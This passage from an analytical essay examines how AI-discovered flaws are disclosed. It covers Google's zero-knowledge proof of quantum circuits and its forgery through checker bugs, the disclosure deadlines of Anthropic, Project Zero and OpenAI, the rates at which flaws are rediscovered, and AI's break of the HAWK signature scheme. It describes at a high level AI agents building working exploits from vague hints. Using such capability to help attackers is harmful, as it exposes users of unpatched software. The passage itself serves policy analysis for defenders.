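An ordinary computer can do this because the circuits use only a restricted set of quantum operations. The published limits for a single point addition were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other. The full attack performs 28 such additions, each of which needs about 200,000 extra gates to look up values in a table. The total is about 81 million gates for the first circuit and 64 million for the second, within the 90 million and 70 million that Google announced.

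Passing 9,024 tests doesn't prove that a circuit is always right. A circuit that gave a wrong answer on 1 input in 1,000 would pass them all with probability 0.999<sup>9024</sup>, or about 1 in 8,300. Any change to the circuit produces a new set of tests, so a cheat could keep making harmless changes to a faulty circuit and expect to get a set that it passes after about 8,300 attempts.

Google therefore claims only that each circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with a probability of at most about 2<sup>-130</sup>, too small for any realistic number of attempts to produce a pass. An accuracy of 99% is enough because Shor's algorithm tolerates some errors. If 1% of the values in a calculation are wrong, the algorithm fails at most 1% of the time.

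*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, objects that Google's proof covers point addition but not the rest of the algorithm, and that it can't show that engineers can build half a million qubits with low enough error rates. Outsiders can check the claim that Google chose to prove, but they can't inspect the circuit for mistakes or improvements. The paper also objects that Google did not spell out how errors build up over 28 additions. This objection is weaker, because even if the errors simply added up to 28%, an attacker would probably just have to repeat the attack a few times. Symbolic Software trusts Google's team but worries about less careful groups following its example, and it calls for independent teams to reproduce the result.

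### How Trail of Bits forged a better proof

In April 2026, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that passed Google's check and beat both circuits on every measure. It showed 1,164 qubits, less than half as many total operations, and no Toffoli gates. An expert would have found the zero suspicious, but Ryan could have made the proof show any number.

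Ryan had exploited two bugs in the checking program rather than discovered a better circuit. To save time, the program did not check that every instruction in the secret circuit was valid, and certain invalid instructions made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting the gate. It also let a gate use the same qubit as input and output, which allowed a circuit to erase information. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so no quantum computer could run such a circuit. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

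Google fixed the program and reissued its proofs with the same limits. Babbush and colleagues posted the revised paper on 15 April. The forgery had shown that a false claim could pass the old check, but not that Google's claim was false, and Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific result was unaffected.

The bugs were in ordinary software, not in the cryptography behind the proof. AI models now find thousands of flaws in this kind of software. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof systems instead of scientific experts. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published its simulator and clear instructions for generating proofs, so a finder who hides the checking program as well as the secret deserves much less confidence.

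Trail of Bits also argues that a proof can't replace eventual disclosure. It says that in ordinary coordinated disclosure, finders wait about 30 days after a patch so users can install it, then publish the technical details to help defenders. A zero-knowledge proof can persuade people that a patch is urgent, but it doesn't give defenders those details, and other researchers can't build on a result they can't see. The argument is strong for a software flaw, because the full report can follow within weeks. Elliptic curves have no patch from which to count the 30 days, so Google's approach could have kept the circuits secret for years.

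### How long the secret lasted

Google's secrecy was effective for about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published two open circuits that nearly matched Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), his circuits use about 1.5% more qubits and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates than Google's.

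Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, had not expected them to stay secret through the year. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) gives three reasons why proofs like this fail to protect a secret. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, because nobody has to worry that the search is hopeless. And the proof identifies the people who know the secret, so a criminal or a government knows whom to threaten.

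The first two reasons amount to a serious objection to zero-knowledge disclosure, because proof that something is possible already guides rivals. Google's numbers also gave them a target. Gidney mentions a public challenge on the same problem that came directly from the paper, and *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to build the circuit that solves it with the fewest resources. In *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report circuits from that competition with resource counts below Google's low-gate limits, but caution that differences in counting and testing rule out a strict comparison. A company called WarpSpeed then announced a circuit with 1,205 qubits and fewer than a million Toffoli gates, as quantumzeitgeist reports. The company also released its own zero-knowledge proof.

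Schrottenloher's success is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems, because he had more than the proof to work from. Four months before the announcement, Google's team had published the key multiplication technique in a paper on a different algorithm. Gidney writes that anyone could have worked out the secret by reading the team's earlier papers, and Schrottenloher did. A finding that can't be worked out from earlier papers might stay secret for longer.

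In March, Babbush and Neven urged other research teams to disclose in the same way. By June, Gidney had concluded, "We should just publish openly." He is probably right about elliptic curves. Replacing them will take years, so two months of secrecy protected almost nobody. The open circuits also provided the independent confirmation that Symbolic Software had asked for.

In software, two months could be long enough to produce a patch, but a public proof might give away more, because naming a program with a serious flaw would show attackers where to point their own models. Anthropic avoids this by hiding the project's name in its ledger until the disclosure window closes.

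### Choosing a method

| Method | What the public can check | What leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reviewers | Who the reviewers are and what they concluded, if the finder publishes this | Everything, to the reviewers | Expert time, and the risk of a leak |
| Hash commitment | After the reveal, that the report existed when outsiders first saw the hash | Almost nothing, if nobody can guess the text | Very little, apart from keeping outside records of the dates |
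| Zero-knowledge proof | Before any reveal, that the exact claim is true, if the checking program has no bugs | That the attack is possible, what it costs, and who has it | Writing and auditing the program |

Zero-knowledge proofs now take less work to produce. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* says they used to require months of specialised development. Succinct makes SP1 and has an interest in saying so, but Google's checking program was indeed ordinary code in a common programming language. Google's proof will be convincing only until there is a quantum computer large enough to run the attack, because the proof system itself relies on elliptic curves and such a computer could forge the proof.

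A zero-knowledge proof works only for a claim that a program can test. Mythos's attack on the LEA cipher qualifies in principle, although proving hours of computation would take a lot of computing power. Its attack on AES can't be proved this way because nobody can run it.

Outsiders can test a key-recovery attack much as Anthropic tested the one on LEA, except that a sceptic picks the key and gives the finder only what a real attacker would have. If the finder recovers the key, the attack works, and the sceptic has learned little about the method beyond how long it took.

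A capability finding is harder to prove in these ways because a hash or a proof can show that a laboratory has an attack, but not that its model found the attack with little human help. To check that, reviewers would need the model's records or access to the model itself.

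## Deadlines and pace for reporting software flaws

When a finder reports a flaw privately, the maintainer needs to know how long it will stay private. Until recently, Project Zero and Anthropic both allowed 90 days. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced that it would move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. On 16 November, Anthropic announced a 30-day window for serious flaws, starting on 1 January 2027. OpenAI sets no deadline.

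The shorter windows are a response to AI, which helps attackers find the same flaws sooner. But AI also gives maintainers far more flaws to repair. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12.4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, as far as the company knew. If they can't work faster, shorter deadlines will mean publishing more unpatched flaws.

### Three policies

Anthropic's new deadline depends on severity. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits to no date, and the company usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing. Project Zero has the simplest rule, which Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) calls "Full X". The team publishes X days after the report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. All three policies are voluntary, unlike the deadlines set by some laws.

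| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress | Case by case | None, apart from rare exceptions |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish, with no set period | 7 days |
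| Silence from the maintainer | Outside coordinator after 15 days, publication at the deadline | May publish or tell a government body | Publication at the deadline |
| Delay between patch and full details | Generally 30 days | No set period | None beyond the deadline itself |

Under its previous policy, Anthropic set a 90-day deadline for every flaw, turned to a coordinator after 30 days without a reply, and published the full details 45 days after the patch.

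Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 5 January 2027. If the maintainer hasn't replied by 20 January, the company will try to bring in a coordinator. It will publish on 4 February, or on 18 February if it grants an extension. Under the old rule the deadline would have been 5 April. For a serious flaw, the coordinator will have 15 days between taking on the case and publication, down from 60.

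If the maintainer releases a patch early, on 25 January, Anthropic can make the flaw public at once but will generally withhold the full technical details until 24 February. Garrity objected that the older policy contradicted itself on this point, because one sentence promised details as soon as a patch was out and another promised a wait. Anthropic kept both sentences and changed the numbers. It probably intends to tell users what to update first and explain how the flaw works later, but it doesn't define the difference between public disclosure and full technical details. It is also unclear how much Anthropic will publish on 4 February if there is no patch, which is when that difference matters most.

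Project Zero doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of detail. The team publishes everything on day 90, whether the vendor patched the flaw on day 47 or that same day. Until November, vendors who met the deadline got 30 more days for users to install the patch, and vendors who had nearly finished could get a 14-day grace period. Silvanovich says the team can no longer negotiate each case because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Publishing on a fixed date can also be automated, because it needs no agreement.

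Removing the grace period could lead to more flaws becoming public before they are patched. Project Zero introduced it after a vendor's monthly update fell two days after a deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws reported while it was available, vendors fixed 238 during the grace period and only 60 went public without a patch. With no grace period, up to 298 (15.5%) would have gone public unpatched. The number would probably have been lower, because some vendors would have worked faster knowing they had no extra time. Project Zero can still make exceptions, but it has done so only five times in 12 years.

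OpenAI described its open-ended approach as "developer-friendly" and expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix. But maintainers can't rely on having extra time, because OpenAI may publish without their consent if they don't respond, seem unlikely to act, or haven't acted diligently, or if publishing is in the public interest. A volunteer who has had a report for two months can't tell whether OpenAI considers their progress diligent.

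Silvanovich also rejects deadlines based on severity, because severity affects how much harm an attack does but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw. That is true, but a maintainer with limited time should consider both the harm and the likelihood. A single deadline has little downside for Project Zero because it only reports flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic also reports many trivial flaws, such as the 44 low-severity findings it sent to curl, so it makes sense for it to allow 15 extra days for lesser flaws.

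### The chance that someone else finds the flaw

A simple model shows what a shorter window can achieve. Suppose that other people find a given flaw at a constant rate *r*. The chance that at least one of them has found it by day *T* is then

1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>

If there is a 15% chance that someone rediscovers the flaw within a year, *r* is about 0.163 per year. The chance of rediscovery is 3.9% over 90 days and 1.3% over 30 days, so a 30-day window prevents about one rediscovery for every 38 flaws. At ten times the rate, the chances are 33% and 12.5%, and the 30-day window prevents one rediscovery for every five flaws. The case for 30 days therefore depends heavily on how much AI has raised the rate.

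The best measurements predate capable AI. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in products such as Chrome and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The figures for Android were higher, with 13.9% rediscovered within 60 days, 20% within 90 days, and just over 21% within 120 days. A constant rate of rediscovery that matches the 60-day figure also predicts the 90-day figure, but its prediction of 26% at 120 days is too high. A constant rate is therefore a fair guide for the windows at issue here. For Android, it implies a 7% chance of rediscovery within 30 days, so a shorter window would have made a real difference even before capable AI.

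In the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year, a much lower figure than Herr and colleagues'. But Herr and colleagues counted repeat reports of flaws that vendors already knew about, which are probably easier to find. RAND looked at flaws that skilled attackers had chosen to keep, and it could not count anyone who rediscovered one and did not disclose it. Flaws found by a widely available model are probably more like the ones Herr and colleagues counted.

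The evidence from 2026 is mostly individual cases. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing but gives no rate. Garrity describes a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the security company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported the same flaws.

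These cases show that separate finders can discover the same flaw, but not how often this happens. Nothing here establishes a tenfold increase. Anthropic is well placed to measure the rate, because it knows when it reported each flaw and maintainers often tell it when they already knew about one. Publishing that rate would help justify a 30-day window more than further examples would.

### From patch to exploit

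Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a patched program, work out what flaw was fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Finders used to wait before publishing the full details because this work took time. Silvanovich now assumes that it takes none, and calls this assumption "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" of how attackers behave.

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), a software maintainer, describes publishing a proposed fix for review in August 2026. The fix was for a web library written in the programming language OCaml. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website received requests that tried to exploit the same flaw. Madhavapeddy concludes that automated programs watch public code for fixes. One website's log is weak evidence for this, since scanners constantly send requests of this common type to all kinds of sites.

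Madhavapeddy's other experience is more worrying. Before the fix was public, the maintainer told DeepSeek V4 Pro, a freely available model, roughly what kind of flaw to look for. The model found several related flaws, and an AI agent built a working attack on a local test server in under a minute. Anyone who had heard a rumour of the flaw could have done the same.

An older experiment that Madhavapeddy cites supports the point about hints. Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 13 of them when given each flaw's public CVE description, but only one without the descriptions. The sample is small and today's models are much stronger, but the descriptions clearly accounted for most of the agent's success.

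Real attacks can follow quickly too. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the security notice, although nobody had published a proof of concept. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, attackers took 20 hours.

Madhavapeddy also cites Google's M-Trends report, which puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, down from about 63 days in 2018–19. A negative number means that, on average, attackers used a flaw before the patch came out. The average covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few attacks that went unnoticed for months can pull it well below zero. It is evidence that attackers often exploit flaws before patches are released, but it doesn't measure how quickly they use a patch to develop an exploit or how many patched flaws they attack.

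If attackers can learn what they need from the patch, waiting 30 days to explain it mainly keeps the details from defenders. Project Zero's approach therefore seems better than Anthropic's for open-source software, where anyone can read the patch. A delay may be more useful for closed-source programs, because attackers first have to reconstruct the change from the compiled program, although AI is making that easier too.

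A patch protects users only after they install it. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Google can push updates directly to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy points out that projects such as OCaml and Docker don't control the machines that run their software.

Sometimes a patch doesn't reach the companies that have to pass it on, which Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap." For example, a chipmaker may have fixed its driver while phone makers have yet to add the fix to their own updates. To alert those companies, Project Zero began publishing the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting each flaw. Willis argued that this would not help attackers because the notices contained no technical details.

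That argument is weaker if a rumour is enough to find a flaw. However, the notices are vague. An entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* for a report on 30 October 2026 gives only "Apple", "Image Frameworks" and a deadline of 28 January 2027. Madhavapeddy's model had a much more specific hint, which gave the type of flaw and the code to search. Project Zero's notice probably reveals little about a flaw in a large product, but for a small library the name alone could be a useful hint.

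### The order of events

Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC built a model that combines these races. In *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2022), they describe disclosure as six events:

1. the vendor learns of the flaw
2. a fix is ready
3. users install the fix
4. the public learns of the flaw
5. an exploit becomes public
6. attacks begin

This is also the best order for the events. Some other orders are impossible, because a vendor can't fix a flaw before learning of it and users can't install a fix before it exists. In the model, a public exploit also immediately reveals the flaw to the public, and the vendor immediately hears of any public flaw. These constraints leave 70 possible orders.

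To separate skill from luck, Householder and Spring work out what would happen if every event that could come next were equally likely. At the start, four events are possible: the vendor learns of the flaw, the public learns of it, an exploit appears, or attacks begin. In the first three cases, the vendor learns of the flaw before any attack, so the chance that it does is 3/4. The fix then has a 1/2 chance of being ready before the first attack, and if it is, users have a 1/2 chance of installing it before the first attack. The chance that users install the fix before attacks begin is therefore 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 19%.

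In the same model, a private report triples the chance that a fix is ready before the public learns of the flaw, from 11% to 33%, because the vendor already knows about it. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 96.9% of the flaws Project Zero reported before they were published, counting fixes made in the grace period, which is too far above 33% to be explained by luck.

A deadline sets the latest date on which the public will learn of the flaw, and is meant to get it fixed sooner. Suppose the patch will be ready on day 60 whatever the deadline is. With a 90-day deadline, there is a 23% chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch is out, even at the tenfold rate of rediscovery. With a 30-day deadline, the flaw is public for 30 days before there is a patch. Shortening the deadline only helps if it makes maintainers finish sooner.

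### How fast maintainers can work

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the reports (71.5%) and patched 629 of the flaws (12.4%).

Maintainers will eventually fix more than the 12.4%, because many of the reports were recent. The number of reports had more than tripled since late May. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing, and others may reasonably decide that a flaw isn't worth fixing. However, fewer users are safe than the figure suggests, because a flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, even if few people have installed it.

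Project Zero's vendors did much better, but they had an easier task. Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws in total by July 2025. Anthropic reported more than twice as many in about a year, many of them to volunteers.

Anthropic has not enforced its own deadline consistently either. Three weeks after the company launched its public ledger of findings, Garrity counted ten that were overdue and 168 more that would reach the 90-day limit within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still withholding serious flaws that had passed the deadline, and gave their maintainers 30 more days before it would publish. The extra time may have been kind to volunteers, but a deadline only gets people to act if they expect the finder to keep it. Project Zero had published 95 flaws without a patch by July 2025, so vendors had good reason to take its deadlines seriously.

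A deadline also doesn't start until the finder sends the report. Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its candidate flaws at its early pace. The backlog has since grown. From late May to early November the company reported about 21 flaws a day, and at that rate, reporting the remaining candidates would take more than four years. Many will turn out to be false or trivial, so the actual time is shorter. Even so, at a modest rediscovery rate of 15% a year, a flaw that waits two years has a 28% chance of being found by someone else. That wait can matter far more than the 60 days Anthropic has cut from its deadline.

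### Agreeing on a pace

Anthropic's promise to agree on a pace with each project doesn't cover flaws that attackers are already using. Pacing helps volunteers, but it also delays when anyone can start fixing some flaws.

Suppose a project can repair 10 flaws a month and a laboratory has found 60. If the laboratory reports them all at once with a 90-day deadline, the project will repair 30 and the other 30 will go public without a patch. With a 30-day deadline, 50 will go public unpatched. If the laboratory sends 10 a month, the project can meet either deadline. But the laboratory will then report the last batch five months after the first, and at the tenfold rate someone else will have found about half the flaws in that batch by then.

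Sending the flaws in batches still seems better, because the other finder may be another defender, whereas publication certainly informs attackers. The laboratory can also send the most dangerous flaws first. The example shows that a shorter deadline reduces how many flaws a project can have open at once and still repair on time, though not how many it can repair in a year. Laboratories that shorten their deadlines should therefore send smaller batches.

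A pace agreed with one laboratory doesn't bind the others. If three laboratories each send 10 flaws a month to the same project, the project will fall behind even though each laboratory has kept to its agreed pace. The laboratories would need to share a single queue for each project, or let the maintainers set a total for all of them combined.

### Patches, money and coordinators

Laboratories could also help maintainers work faster. Anthropic already supplies candidate patches where it can, and argues that models can now help write fixes. Madhavapeddy replies that writing a security patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than finding the flaw. Project Zero has likewise seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. Curl's maintainers had to rewrite most of the patches Anthropic suggested. A supplied patch is a useful start, but someone who knows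 the program still has to check it.

In a May 2026 paper that Madhavapeddy quotes, Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now "defender remediation throughput", or how fast defenders can repair flaws. They recommend using AI to help maintainers check, rank and fix flaws rather than just to find more of them.

Maintainers need access to good models for this. Madhavapeddy first asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to examine the library, but its security restrictions blocked the request, and the maintainer had no access to Project Glasswing. Madhavapeddy then used DeepSeek's model, which attackers can also use, so in this case the restriction hindered a defender without keeping the same help from attackers. Anthropic now invites maintainers to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts these restrictions for legitimate defensive work.

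Anthropic also offers eligible open-source maintainers a free six-month subscription to Claude Ultra. That may speed up their work, but it doesn't pay for their time, and they will still receive reports after the six months end. In the PHP case, OpenAI led a coalition that included Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while the others contributed research and prepared protections for websites before publication. The effort took about two months. Few projects will get this much help, and even PHP's maintainers needed longer than the 44 days that Anthropic's new policy would normally allow with an extension.

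The shorter deadlines will also affect coordinators. By 2 November, maintainers hadn't replied to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some of those reports were recent, but if even half had gone to coordinators after 15 days, coordinators would have received more than 700 cases from a single finder. In July, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported the launch of Akrites, an effort to handle disclosures on this scale.

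The CVE Program has more stable funding than it had in 2025, when its future was in doubt. *Policy Pulse* reports that it gained a protected budget line in January 2026 and that a proposed US law would place it permanently within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and require a plan to modernise the program. Anthropic's findings account for only 230 CVE records so far, and the wider rise in reports is a bigger problem for the program than reports from any one laboratory.

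### Objections to shorter deadlines

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws before it changed its policy. Their main concern was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to attack while vendors were still improving their repair process. Silvanovich accepted this, so Project Zero will take more than a year to reach a 30-day deadline. Anthropic's change is more abrupt and takes effect about six weeks after its announcement.

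The vendors also worried that if one finder set a short deadline, engineers might fix its reports first even when others were more serious. Project Zero had seen this happen under its 90-day rule and suggested that more researchers adopt deadlines, so that vendors would have to consider all reports together. That would work if the deadlines were similar, but in early 2027 a flaw could have 30 days, 60 days or no deadline depending on whether Anthropic, Project Zero or OpenAI found it. A maintainer who worked in order of deadline would leave OpenAI's reports until last, however dangerous the flaws were.

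Their third concern was that vendors who can't meet a deadline may stop trying. Silvanovich hopes that a "challenging but realistic" schedule will avoid this. It may be realistic for large companies, which can hire engineers and rebuild their release systems. A volunteer can't do either, and a shorter deadline is unlikely to speed up a project that already leaves reports unanswered for a month.

Anthropic acknowledges that the change may put more pressure on maintainers, and offers the patches, pacing and extensions already described. Extensions may not help the maintainers who need them most, since only those making progress can get one. Someone who is ill or on holiday for the first three weeks of January could return to find that a coordinator has the case and publication is two weeks away.

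Both organisations tie their deadlines to the quality of the report. Silvanovich considers it reasonable for vendors to treat low-quality reports differently, because Project Zero's policy assumes that each flaw is reproducible, reachable and clearly explained. Anthropic's new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that the company hasn't said what deadline those findings have instead. This could affect many maintainers, since no outside firm checked most of the reports Anthropic has sent so far. Anthropic should tell maintainers the deadline, because they can't decide what to fix first without knowing which reports will go public and when.

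The evidence for a 30-day deadline is strongest for a serious flaw in a product with a paid security team that can send updates directly to users. For a volunteer project with dozens of open reports, an agreed pace would probably protect users better than a 30-day deadline that the project can't meet. Some flaws would take any team more than 30 days to fix. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timeline for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

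## Disclosing a safeguard that must be replaced

Setting a disclosure deadline won't lead to a patch if the safeguard's underlying method has failed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) distinguishes coding errors in encryption software, which an updated library fixes, from weaknesses in an algorithm's design, which affect every correct implementation. When the design is weak, users have to choose larger keys or a different algorithm.

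The finder then has no single person to tell. Someone who finds a flaw in curl can tell its maintainers, but no one group maintains a widely used cipher. A standards body published it, programmers wrote it into libraries and chips, and other companies built those into products. The standards body can withdraw its approval, but it can't change anybody's software.

All these parties need to know enough to act, and any of them could leak the secret. If each of 100 organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

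Replacement is also slow. Entrust's *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cites US government guidance that new standards have taken 10 to 20 years to reach full use. According to the forum post *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns*, Microsoft took almost 10 years to retire SHA-1, an outdated hash function.

Few secrets would last that long. If outsiders have a 15% chance of rediscovering a weakness each year, they have an 80% chance of finding it within 10 years. The 15% rate comes from software flaws and may not apply to mathematics, but Google's quantum circuits stayed secret for only two months. A finder who waits for everyone to replace the safeguard before disclosing the weakness will probably be too late.

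### The HAWK case

The best-documented case of AI finding a weakness of this kind involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let a browser check that a website is authentic, for example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard that would resist quantum computers. In May 2026 it became one of nine candidates in the third round, and the only one based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

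*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) quotes NIST's reasons for advancing HAWK, including its strong performance and simple arithmetic. NIST also encouraged further analysis of the mathematical assumption behind it. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices described differently have the same shape. The designers start with a very orderly lattice and disguise it, and anyone who can undo the disguise can forge signatures.

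In 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved that a certain extra symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the size of the problem an attacker has to solve, but they didn't know of a symmetry that an attacker could use. Claude Mythos Preview found one. The model worked with one Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management. One of the model's agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

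| Key size | Purpose | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2<sup>64</sup> | 2<sup>38</sup> |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2<sup>150</sup> | 2<sup>108</sup> |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2<sup>288</sup> | 2<sup>182</sup> |

For the smallest key, the computation needed for an attack fell by a factor of 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million. Those figures come from Anthropic's announcement. The technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), gives 2<sup>62</sup> and 2<sup>38</sup> for a single run of the most computationally intensive step. The figures for the larger keys count all the elementary operations in an attack, so they aren't directly comparable with the first row. Breaking either of the larger keys is still far beyond any attacker's ability.

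Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the work to the US government and to companies. The designers reviewed the work and helped credit earlier research, which Straznickas and Weis say is harder when AI has assisted. On 28 July, Anthropic published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. The designers could decide that quickly because they had already had weeks to check the attack.

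HAWK's team could have kept the scheme secure by doubling its parameters. But HAWK's selling point was efficiency, and The Hacker News reports that the team thought the obvious fixes would make it uncompetitive. Someone on the mailing list had already pointed out that the largest version of HAWK took up about as much space as a signature scheme NIST had standardised.

Other people were close to the same discovery while Anthropic and HAWK's designers kept it private. A draft dated 17 July described a weaker attack by a different route, and the draft's author later attributed that attack to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached results similar to the model's later that week. If HAWK had been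 in use, the attack might have stayed secret for a few weeks.

The same summer produced a false alarm. On 25 June, four researchers published a paper arguing that a far faster kind of attack could break HAWK, though they cautioned that they had not tested their assumptions. Saarinen tried to build the attack with AI models and within two days found that one assumption seemed to fail. The paper implied that doubling the size of the problem would require about eight times as many attempts, but a quantity closely tied to the number of attempts grew about 360-fold. A similar mistake about a widely used cipher could cause a needless migration that costs far more than a false bug report, so a finder should get independent confirmation before advising anyone to migrate.

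### Why HAWK was an easy case

Nobody relied on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the whole method and working code without endangering anyone. HAWK's ten designers were the obvious people to tell, and NIST's mailing list exists partly so that people can announce attacks on candidates. The designers had also supplied a small key on which anyone could test an attack.

Replacements were also available. NIST had finalised its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, and the attack doesn't work on any of them. There had also been a more serious break during NIST's process in 2022, when human researchers completely broke SIKE, another candidate. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that an improved version of the SIKE attack broke the high-security variant in only a couple of hours. SIKE was not in use as a standard either.

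A cipher that protects bank payments would have almost none of these advantages. In its announcement, Anthropic asks how researchers should react if a model finds a weakness with an immediate real-world impact, and leaves the question to academia, government and industry. The question became more urgent later in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses to the US government.

The cryptographer Matthew Green is fairly optimistic, arguing on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that AI could not have become good at this work at a better time, because organisations are already replacing their public-key cryptography to prepare for quantum computers. Finding a bad candidate now is certainly less disruptive than finding it after everyone has installed it. But many of the replacements depend on lattices, and the forum post that described SHA-1's slow retirement also warned against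 relying on them so heavily. If a model found an attack on lattices in general, organisations partway through the move would have to choose a different replacement.

The move also leaves out many obscure systems. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* describes proprietary ciphers in industrial equipment and cheap connected devices as the greatest concern. Few experts have studied these ciphers, but at $100,000 per attack, someone can now afford to. Many owners don't know which ciphers their equipment contains, and some of it can never be updated.

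### When to start moving

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple rule for deciding when to replace encryption. Slides published by CryptoExperts (2016) set it out and refer readers to Mosca's *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015). The rule uses three periods:

- *x* is how many years the data must stay secret
- *y* is how many years the migration will take
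- *z* is how many years remain until someone can break the current method

If *x* + *y* > *z*, the organisation should act now.

The secrecy period matters because attackers can copy encrypted data today and store it until they can read it. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and a summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) attributes the warning to NIST. Switching to better encryption later doesn't protect copies that attackers already have.

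Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 10 years, needs 5 years to migrate to a new encryption method, and expects the old one to be broken in 8 years. It should start now, because 10 + 5 is more than 8. An attacker who copies a record sent today can read it from year 8, though it must stay secret until year 10. The last record sent under the old method, in year 5, must stay secret until year 15, so a copy will be readable for the last seven of those 10 years.

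To protect every record, the hospital would have had to start its five-year migration seven years ago and finish it two years ago. Starting today is still worthwhile, because each year of delay adds another year of records that attackers can store and later read. If the hospital waits more than three years, it will still be using the old method when the break arrives, and attackers will be able to read its messages as it sends them. The CryptoExperts slides single out this worse case, in which migration alone takes longer than the time left before the break (*y* > *z*).

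The calculation is different for signatures because they don't hide anything. An attacker who learns to forge them in year 8 still can't read old messages, so a hospital that replaces its signatures by year 5 is mostly safe. The exceptions are things people must trust for a long time, such as a signed contract or a device that accepts any update with the right signature and can't be given a new key. The US government's deadlines fit this difference. The White House's order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, cites the risk that attackers will later decrypt stored data. According to Palo Alto Networks' *NIST and PQC Readiness*, agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace the methods that set up encryption keys in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 to replace signatures.

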